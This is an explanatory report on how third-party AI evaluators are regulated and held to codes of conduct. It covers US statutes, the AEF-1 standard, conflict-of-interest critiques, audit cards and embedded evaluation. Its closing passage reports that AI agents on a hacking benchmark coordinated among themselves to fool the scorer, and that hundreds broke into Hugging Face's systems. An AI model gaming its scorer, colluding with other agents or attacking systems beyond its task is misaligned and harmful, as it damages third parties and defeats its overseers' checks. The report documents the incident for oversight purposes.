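# Codes of conduct for organisations that evaluate AI systems, where no licence is required

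## AI evaluators and the law that applies to them

AI evaluators are organisations that test AI systems, or examine the safety practices of the companies that build them (developers), and report what they find. A third-party evaluator is one from outside the developer. Policymakers worried about serious risks from AI are increasingly turning to evaluators, as CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October.

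As of December 2026, nobody needs a licence to evaluate an AI system, whereas a financial auditor in most countries needs one and can lose it. An AI evaluator's conduct depends instead on its contracts with developers, ordinary law, and any code of conduct it has adopted. A code of conduct is a written set of rules on independence, competence, disclosure and reporting that an organisation says it follows. One example is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard on minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

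### Who evaluates, and who pays

Several of the best-known evaluators are small research organisations. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people running them, and Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for inspecting how models behave. Large commercial firms are also starting to evaluate AI systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Governments run their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which sometimes test models jointly.

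The usual product is a written finding about one version of one model: whether it can break into a computer network unaided, for instance, or whether its safeguards hold against a determined user. Some evaluators also judge the company, including its security and how it takes decisions about safety. How much a finding is worth depends on what the evaluator got to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor leans heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. At the top level the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible, so anyone who trusts an evaluator's report today is also trusting the developer. (Staff of METR, Apollo Research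 and Transluce are among the paper's authors, so this is partly the field's opinion of itself.)

Users, policymakers, investors and insurers all want evaluators' reports, but the evaluator's agreement is with the developer. Brundage and colleagues write that access to non-public information depends on individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised some outside evaluators access close to an employee's. This lets those evaluators see more, but they still depend on the developer for access.

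Evaluators have several sources of funding. Sometimes the developer commissions and pays for the evaluation. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the bond market, where the company issuing a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Other evaluators rely on philanthropic grants and test models at the developer's invitation, while taxes fund government institutes. Developers also give evaluators free credits for using their models.

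Refusing fees does not by itself make an evaluator independent. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a developer that opts in to an evaluation still controls the terms and may restrict what the evaluator reports. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who controlled the computing power, funding and model access in twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. They treated a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, and a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the provider can take them back. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources to run it were at most partly independent. The sample of twelve projects is small and includes only well-documented ones. But the same division appeared among the mostly rich members of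 the joint exercises, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

Outsiders usually cannot find out what share of an evaluator's income comes from the developer whose system it is testing unless the evaluator volunteers it. An American charity must file a yearly public tax return that gives its total revenue, but it can generally leave its donors' names out of the public copy. A privately held evaluation firm does not have to publish its revenue or say who pays it.

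### Licences and weaker kinds of recognition

People in this debate often confuse licensing, designation and registration. Under licensing, an organisation needs a public body's permission to do the work, and that body can withdraw it. Designation is official recognition that an evaluator meets set criteria; an evaluator without it may still work but may not use the title. Registration puts an organisation's name and details on a public list. Compulsory registration resembles licensing, though the registrar may check only that the form is complete, not that the applicant is competent.

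Accreditation is a specialised body's judgement that an organisation is competent to carry out a given type of assessment, as when a laboratory gets approval to test drinking water. Certification is a statement that the product, process or person assessed meets a standard, as when an accredited laboratory certifies a boiler.

Licences, designations, accreditations and voluntary codes differ in what happens when an evaluator loses its status or breaks the code. An evaluator that loses its licence must stop work. One that loses its designation or accreditation loses the title and any clients who came for the title. Breaking a voluntary code has no automatic consequence.

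Some codes have a "comply or explain" rule, under which an organisation either follows each provision or states publicly that it does not, and why. This allows organisations to depart from the code for good reasons. An organisation that departs from it without saying so has made a false statement about itself, which is more likely to have legal consequences than failing to live up to an ideal.

### The statutes

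American legislators have settled on the name "independent verification organisation", or IVO, for an evaluator with official standing. That status is a designation in California, but the federal bills would make it a licence.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | From when | Does an evaluator need permission to work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | A state agency, and evaluators that seek designation | Agency rules due by 1 January 2028 | No |
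| California AB 1405 | Law | Anyone offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" | 1 January 2029 | Must register, for covered audits only |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | At most five evaluators that join a pilot | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | Only to join the pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 at the earliest | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill in committee | Frontier developers, in tiers by size, and licensed evaluators | Not in force | Yes, to act as an IVO |
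| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, since split up | Large frontier developers and licensed evaluators | Not in force | Yes, to act as an IVO |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Final since July 2025 | Developers that sign it | On signing | No |

Illinois has done the most to create demand for AI auditors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance with the act every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement unique among the states, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the California and New York laws on frontier models contain no such mandate. The act's engrossed text defines a large frontier developer as one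 with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards. No public body decides who is competent, so in practice the developer decides when it picks the auditor.

That text also forbids either side from holding a financial interest in the other, and the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's result. The developer therefore can't cut the fee after a bad report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants the contract renewed a reason to please it. The publication requirement is probably more useful. The auditor's report must set out its methods, any conflicts of interest among its staff and its procedures for managing them, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within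 30 days. A conflict of interest here is a financial, personal or career tie that gives an evaluator a reason to reach a particular finding.

California's SB 813 is less strict. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Grounds the agency must consider include conflicts of interest, misstatements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated evaluator may take payment from the party it assesses, at market rates and on terms that do not depend on the result, and must report yearly on changes to its funding that bear on its independence. Developers do not have to hire one, but an audit can help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence,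 though not conclusive.

AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed, is the closest thing to a licence in current law. From 1 January 2029, no person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Applicants must provide contact details, the standards they apply, the basis for any claims about their accuracy, and a description of at most 500 words. They do not have to pass an examination. Once registered, auditors have legally binding duties similar to those in a code of conduct. An auditor may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who in the past twelve months held a job with the developer that materially involved the subject of the audit. Its report must list what it could not assess. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for a violation, after giving notice and a chance to correct it. The final version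 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they are working on the audit; an earlier draft barred them from taking one for twelve months afterwards.

The statute applies to evaluators who carry out "covered" audits, meaning audits of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. A review of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish would seem to qualify. A test for a research paper of whether a new model can design a pathogen probably would not, and much of what METR or Apollo Research publishes is closer to that kind of test. The law deems accountants to meet its independence rules if they follow their profession's own code and standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

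Section 47 of Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each IVO proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure that level. Developers who pass can use the verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage, but not against the state. The commissioner can revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified later causes the harm the programme was meant to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. Few rules in this field tie consequences for an evaluator to how its verdicts turn out. Kalkar and colleagues also record a Virginia law that only commissions a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill for a "voluntary licence", which would be a designation in the terms used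 here.

So far, only federal bills would create a real licence. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Section 112 of that act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, license IVOs and would have required large developers to retain them. The sponsors then split up the draft and put its safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Under that bill, an under secretary would license and oversee IVOs, and each "very large" developer would have to retain one for ongoing assessment, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists the thresholds for that tier as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace the FRONTIER Act* says roughly five companies exceed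 them. Developers in the tier below would need an annual independent audit. An IVO could lose its licence for material misrepresentation or for losing its independence.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Its lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the floor in December. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what they will do about AI. A revived bill could also displace existing state law. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California,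 New York and Illinois, including the audit mandate in Illinois.

In the European Union, the AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. External assessment was among the most disputed points in drafting the code. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for making it the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor, and wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators. Under the final code, signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe enough or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The code sets up no accreditation scheme, and evaluators do not need the EU's permission to work.

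### Ordinary law without a licence

General law still applies to an unlicensed evaluator, but much of it depends on the developer to enforce it. This is clearest in contract law, where a developer can sue an evaluator that leaks confidential details or fails to deliver, but an insurer that relied on the evaluator's report usually cannot, because it is not a party to the contract. The developer and evaluator can write a code of conduct into their contract, so that breaking the code also breaches the contract. However, the developer would normally have to make the complaint, and it has little reason to do so if the report is flattering.

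The law of fraud also protects outsiders, but only if the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and the victim relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. An evaluator would be liable for fraud if it made up its results, but not if it ran weak tests and honestly believed the results.

Under the law of negligent misstatement, a person who gives careless information can owe damages to someone who reasonably relied on it. The House of Lords accepted this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), and American courts have a similar rule. Both systems roughly limit this liability to people the speaker had in mind, which makes it hard to apply to a report that anyone can download. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* won because it had given its reference "without responsibility", and an evaluator can print a similar disclaimer on the first page of its report. According to Kalkar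 and colleagues, the draft Great American AI Act would have given licensed evaluators immunity from suit except for wilful misconduct. A licence would therefore largely have replaced liability for carelessness.

The rules most relevant to codes of conduct are those against deceptive practices. A business that says it follows a voluntary code and does not may be deceiving its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules under section 5 of the FTC Act, and it has done so against TRUSTe, a certification company that sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it recertified them every year. In 2014 the Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times, and the company settled for $200,000.

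The Commission's authority is mostly limited to organisations run for profit, so a genuine charity such as METR may fall outside it, leaving state attorneys general to act under their own statutes. A claim must also be definite enough to be false. "We publish every payment from a developer within 30 days" meets that test, but "We strive for independence" hardly does. European consumer law makes this requirement explicit by treating a breach of a code as misleading only where the trader has said it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable, not aspirational. That law covers only dealings with consumers, who rarely buy AI evaluations. The Illinois act has its own ban on misleading statements about safety, but in the engrossed text it applies to developers and not to their auditors.

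### What enforcement by the market needs

What the law leaves alone, clients, funders and readers would have to punish. Their weapon is the reputational sanction: the loss of clients, funding, access or credibility that follows when misconduct becomes known. For it to hold an evaluator to its code, four things have to happen in order:

1. The evaluator discloses the breach, or somebody discovers it.
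2. Someone who cares about it notices.
3. That person is in a position to react.
4. The reaction costs the evaluator more than the breach gained.

A breach is penalised only if it comes to light, someone who cares notices, and that person can and does react. The chances of these three steps, each given the ones before it, are *d*, *n* and *r*. If an evaluator would gain *G* from the breach and lose *L* from the reaction, and is purely calculating, it keeps to the code only when *d* × *n* × *r* × *L* is greater than *G*. If each chance is one half, their product is one eighth, so the loss has to be more than eight times the gain. If any of the chances is zero, no loss is large enough to deter a breach.

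Discovery looks like the weakest step for AI evaluators. Their contracts are private, and an outsider often cannot repeat a test because the developer has since changed the model or never gave anyone else the same access. Published conflict-of-interest statements in Illinois should help from 2028. So should California's AB 1405, which sets up a channel for reporting misconduct and protects employees who use it.

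Other specialists are best placed to notice a breach, and there are few of them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and schools of thought about AI risk. A small community may notice a lapse quickly but be slow to say so publicly.

Readers, funders and developers can each react to an evaluator's conduct. A reader can stop believing the evaluator, which is no loss to the reader and does the evaluator little harm. A funder can stop paying. The developer can do the most damage because it can withdraw both money and access. It has little reason to punish an evaluator who broke a code by going easy on it, but may well have reason to drop one who kept to the code and published something unwelcome. In that case *L* falls on the evaluator who behaved properly, and the inequality gives the wrong answer even if the other steps work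 well.

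## The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a set of conditions that AI evaluators drew up for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published it in December 2025 as "AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". An evaluator that adopts it completes a checklist for each evaluation, covering matters such as conflicts of interest, and publishes the answers. A shared standard gives evaluators a little more bargaining power, because an evaluator that rejects a developer's terms can point out that its rivals should reject them too.

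### The Forum and its members

Kalkar and colleagues' reference list credits AEF-1 to Conrad Stosz as first author, followed by Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster, George Balston, Seth Donoughe, Samira Nedungadi and Michael Chen. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR staff also contributed, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

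*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Forum's eight founding members: Transluce, METR, the research institute RAND, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The Forum had twelve members by late November 2026, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the first of two blog posts by Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who disputes that these organisations are independent.

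Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, as most professions do at first. People who have negotiated with developers know where the pressure comes from, but they may also write the rules to permit their own ties to those companies. In the second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, that about a third are self-citations, and that the standard ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest in medicine and elsewhere. The conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about a page long, while AEF-1 is roughly 19 pages.

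AEF-1 is not yet the standard for the whole field. Apollo Research was not a founding member and published its own conflict-of-interest norms about a week before the December version of AEF-1. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, but an endorsement doesn't oblige anyone to follow them. In September 2026, NPR still described evaluators as working without uniform rules.

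### Independence and conflicts of interest

The conditions are mostly past-tense statements that an evaluator can affirm or not after finishing an evaluation. Section 2.2 sets out the basic condition on independence: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer whose system the evaluator tests. A developer's subsidiary would clearly fail this condition.

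A developer can, however, pay an evaluator without controlling it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as their counterparts in older industries do. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee. Both policies are compatible with section 2.2. The difficult case is an evaluator that earns, say, four-fifths of its income from one developer. The developer owns no part of it and appoints nobody to its board, but could put it out of business by not renewing a contract. The evaluator itself must judge whether that amounts to "financial control". The Illinois audit law is clearer on ownership, since it forbids either side any financial interest in the other.

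Section 2.4, on conflicts of interest, sets a general condition that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", followed by numbered items on particular ties. Item 3 requires the evaluator to disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. Item 5 concerns whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors. The standard's coverage of shares extends beyond the evaluator's own staff to direct equity held by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant.

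The general condition requires an evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest to readers, but not to recuse the conflicted person from the evaluation. Partial recusal is also possible. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, under which a member of a guideline panel with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee of the developer explain how the system works while colleagues score the tests and write the conclusions.

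### Access, resources and the developer's part

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's access and resources. Adan and colleagues summarise these as sufficient technical access, enough computing power for iterative and exploratory testing, enough time, and autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The minimum technical access is open-ended queries, which let the evaluator put any question to the model instead of submitting a fixed list. Ideally, the evaluator can also examine the model's internal workings. Exploratory testing matters because the first round of tests often shows which other tests are needed, and an evaluator with only enough computing power for one round can report a score but can't investigate unexpected results.

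The evaluator makes the declaration, but the developer largely determines whether these conditions are met because it controls access and timing. AEF-1 therefore describes duties for developers without binding them. If a developer allows three days for work that needs three weeks, the evaluator can refuse the job, or do it and disclose that it did not meet the standard. If people read that disclosure, it might embarrass the developer.

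AEF-1 also doesn't help evaluators who can't get access, because, as Adan and colleagues point out, it presupposes an evaluator with enough access for its conditions to apply. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models. A checklist for the whole exercise could look satisfactory without showing that one participant depended on the others for everything except the test material.

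A review that METR did for Anthropic in spring 2026 shows how autonomy works in practice. METR examined Anthropic's published argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains the terms in an appendix. The two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. A general veto is hard to reconcile with autonomy over the presentation of results, because an evaluator who knows that the developer can block the whole review may soften one paragraph to get the rest published. METR attributed the veto to the pilot stage of the process and said that it aimed to restrict future checks to redactions.

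Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, although the review was critical. Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR judged this evidence inadequate, though it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. METR also listed the criticisms it had dropped because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. One was that a respondent had never directly answered the key question.

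The veto was probably less dangerous than it sounds, because the agreement left METR free throughout the process to tell people that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, outsiders could have asked why. An evaluator that has to accept a veto should at least insist on the right to say that an evaluation is under way.

### How an evaluator claims to conform

Evaluators themselves declare conformity with AEF-1 for individual evaluations. METR, for example, could meet every condition in one report and miss two in the next, so a statement on an organisation's website that it follows AEF-1 means little without a completed checklist for the report in question.

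METR has included the checklist in at least two reports: its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI, and its November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, published shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. For the November assessment, METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR disclosed that Anthropic's redactions limited its ability to give more detailed estimates, and that its own team had disagreed on some points. Such disclosures help readers see which numbers to trust less.

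In the November assessment, METR answered "No" to the employment item, meaning that nobody on the team was working for Anthropic or a direct competitor at the time. One evaluator, however, was discussing a job with Anthropic, which Bak-Coleman presents as an example of a loophole being used. METR's answer was accurate, because the evaluator did not yet have the job. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told its readers about them, which the employment item did not require. METR has a separate policy of reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments.

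No regulator is responsible for checking the answers, but outsiders can check some of them. Former employers usually appear on a person's website or in an announcement of their hiring, which is how Bak-Coleman found several of the ties discussed below. Almost no outsider can check whether the evaluator had enough time or whether the developer pressured it to change a conclusion.

The statement "Nobody on the team works for the developer" is definite enough to support a deceptive-practices claim against a commercial evaluator that lies about it. The general condition is much less definite, because it covers "potential" conflicts "relevant" to the evaluation. An evaluator that leaves out a donor's shareholding can say it didn't consider the shareholding relevant, and it would be difficult to prove that it was lying. It is more likely to lose readers' trust than to face a legal penalty.

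### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The first post, dated 28 November 2026, describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Its examples include Guidelight, a Forum member whose chief executive was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and a METR board member who had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman argues that a reasonable outsider wouldn't regard these organisations as independent, any more than they would regard a charity funded by oil money as an independent judge of oil companies, but doesn't accuse anyone of skewing a result.

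People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In response, Bak-Coleman examined the standard for gaps in the second post, dated 3 December.

Recent employment is the clearest gap. The word "simultaneously" in item 5 leaves out a job that ended last month, a finished consulting contract and an offer that the evaluator hasn't yet accepted. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission, and California's AB 1405 covers the past twelve months. Bak-Coleman names Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. METR's progress report for autumn 2025 had announced the hire and described Cunningham as most recently a data scientist at OpenAI, but someone reading the risk report the following May would have had to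 find that announcement themselves.

Bak-Coleman slightly overstates the problem in writing that an evaluator holding a job offer from the developer could still count as independent. Such an offer is plainly a potential conflict of interest, so an evaluator that didn't disclose it would breach the general condition in section 2.4, even if it honestly answered "No" under item 5. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding "or in the past two years, or in discussions about doing so" to item 5 would fix most of this with almost no effort. The IOSCO code for credit rating agencies even has agencies review an analyst's past work when the analyst leaves for a company they helped to rate.

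The text supports the criticism about competitors, because section 2.2 mentions only control by the developer under evaluation. OpenAI could control the evaluator that tests Anthropic, and Anthropic could control the one that tests OpenAI, without breaching the section. The omission is odd because item 5 does cover people who work for direct competitors. An evaluator controlled by a rival would have a motive to be too harsh. If two developers controlled each other's evaluators, each could retaliate against a bad report, so both evaluators might be too lenient.

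Bak-Coleman's real case is milder. In November 2026 OpenAI announced the interpretability company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it (item 3) but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the work (section 2.2). Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Disclosure seems about right for a small stake with no board seat, but much too weak for a controlling one. The Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, went further and called for embedded evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs.

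The criticism about family, friends and colleagues is partly right. Spouses and dependants are a narrow group, and an evaluator whose brother owns a large stake in the developer has a conflict of interest by any ordinary standard. The Forum could easily add parents, siblings and adult children. Requiring evaluators to list all their friends and former colleagues at the developer would be less useful, because in so small a field the lists would be long and nearly identical, and readers would soon skip them. A narrower rule, covering close personal ties to anyone responsible for the system under test, might work.

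Dependence on future access is a deeper problem than these gaps in wording. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, even if the developer never asks it to. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work on "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure avoid findings that might cost them access. They count an evaluator as independent only if, among other things, it can continue its work across model releases and test aggressively without risking its access. A checklist for one evaluation can't establish whether an evaluator meets those conditions. Disclosure wouldn't help much either, since nearly every evaluator would have to disclose that it hopes to be invited back.

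There is little evidence on whether developers punish evaluators who criticise them, but in one case Anthropic didn't punish METR. METR published a critical review in spring, and from August Anthropic gave it what METR called unprecedented access to internal data. However, METR is unusually well known, and its review accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion. A less prominent evaluator with a more damaging finding might have been treated worse. Developers would have to provide the remedy, for instance by signing multi-year agreements that they can't cancel because of an unfavourable report.

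The final criticism concerns rich donors who own shares in the developer. Section 2.2 deals with control by the developer itself, so it does not cover them, and no specific prompt on the checklist would reveal their holdings. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some of these billionaire donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that the concern is the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the donors intend.

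Moving shares to a charity removes the donor's personal gain. But if the charity keeps the shares, it has more to give away when the developer's value rises, and some of that money may go to evaluators. The evaluator then has a small stake in the developer's success. Outsiders cannot tell whether this changes what anyone writes, but a reader would still want to know about it. An evaluator could disclose it in one line if it asked its main donors about their holdings.

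### A former employee and a donor with shares

Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $15 million a year is testing a developer's new model. METR said in late 2025 that its three main workstreams could use roughly that much in 2026. One of the evaluator's engineers left the developer seven months ago and kept shares worth $400,000. A donor who provides $3 million of the evaluator's budget owns $200 million of the developer's shares. If a damning report lowered the share price by 1%, the engineer would lose $4,000 and the donor $2 million.

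The evaluator can affirm section 2.2, because the developer controls neither the evaluator's organisation nor its money. It can answer "No" under item 5, because the engineer no longer works for the developer. The engineer's shares are direct equity, so they fall under the rules on conflicts. If the engineer had given them to a sister before the evaluation began, no specific prompt would cover them. Nothing on the checklist prompts the evaluator to mention the donor's shares, although they are worth $2 million and the engineer's are worth $4,000.

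Judging by the sums alone somewhat exaggerates the donor's importance. The engineer runs the tests and could quietly leave one out, while the donor may never see a draft. Still, the evaluator's management knows it would lose a fifth of its budget if the donor stopped giving.

What the evaluator discloses then depends on how it reads the general condition. METR's policy has a useful test, in which the evaluator writes down the full details of a staff member's potential conflict and considers whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Under that test, the engineer's recent job would probably go into the report. The donor might be left out, because METR's wording refers to staff. Another evaluator with the same facts might read "relevant" narrowly, mention only the engineer's shares, and still claim to follow AEF-1.

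The omission of the engineer's old job is also easier to discover than the omission of the donor's shareholding. A stranger could find the old job in ten minutes, but the shareholding and the donor's name may both be private. If they are, there is almost no chance of discovery, so an evaluator who weighs only the risk of a penalty has no reason to disclose the shareholding.

### Audit Cards

A different approach is to give every report the same headings, so that readers can see what is missing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a template, based on a survey of 25 earlier works and interviews with 10 experts. An audit card has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. The integrity heading covers how the auditors were selected, who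 paid them, and what incentives they had. Throughout the card, auditors should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

Most of the facts that slip past AEF-1's specific items have an obvious place on an audit card:

| Fact about the evaluation | Does a specific AEF-1 item cover it? | Where it belongs on an audit card |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer works for the developer now | Yes | Who the auditors are |
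| An engineer left the developer seven months ago | No | Who the auditors are |
| An engineer owns the developer's shares | Yes | Integrity: incentives |
| An engineer's sister owns the developer's shares | No | Integrity: incentives |
| An engineer is discussing a job with the developer | No | Integrity: incentives |
| A major donor owns the developer's shares | No | Integrity: funding and incentives |

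An audit card makes omissions visible, though it doesn't force evaluators to fill it in honestly. If an evaluator leaves the funding section blank, readers can see the gap. But if AEF-1's checklist has no question about donors' shares, an evaluator can complete every item without mentioning them.

Outsiders can also use the template to score a report. Staufer and colleagues did this for 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. For each of the six headings and the three principles, they gave a report 2 points for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. They scored only what a report disclosed, not the quality of the evaluation, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed the work and why.

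The 20 reports averaged 0.86 out of 2. They scored fairly well on describing what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35). Integrity scored lowest, at 0.15. Only three reports scored above zero on it, and all three came from developers, one from Cohere and two from Google. Every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero on integrity. Twelve of the 20 reports gave some account of the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background, which would include any former job with the developer.

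These scores describe the field before AEF-1 existed, and they give context for Bak-Coleman's criticisms. METR's reports scored zero for integrity in 2024 and early 2025. Its November 2026 assessment has a disclosures section, a completed checklist and, apparently, a note about one evaluator's job talks. AEF-1 may not be the only cause, since METR also has its own policy, but disclosure has clearly improved at METR, which helped write the standard.

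Audit cards also have a weakness on conflicts of interest. To protect auditors' privacy, Staufer and colleagues would let evaluators anonymise and aggregate information about their backgrounds. An evaluator could write only that "two of our nine staff have worked for AI developers", and a reader couldn't tell whether either of them had worked for the developer under evaluation or had run the most important test. AEF-1's items are better because they apply to the people on a particular evaluation and to a particular developer. An evaluator could combine the two by using the audit card's headings for the whole report and answering AEF-1's questions under "integrity". There it could also cover past jobs over a longer period and state what its largest donors own.

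## The embedded-evaluation agreements of autumn 2026

Before autumn 2026, outside evaluators usually got a few days with a finished model. NPR reported, for example, that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and that SecureBio got four. SecureBio noted in its AEF-1 disclosure that, under the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers could see from the disclosure that SecureBio had to rush, but the disclosure did not get it more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

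In embedded evaluation, staff from an outside organisation work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. They are supposed to be able to examine training, internal use and safety practices as well as the final model. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this in September 2026 and had announced agreements with evaluators by mid-November. No law required them to do so, so the agreements are a good test of what evaluators can get by asking.

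### The Hugging Face investigation

Much of the pressure for embedded evaluation came from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to message each other and looked for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

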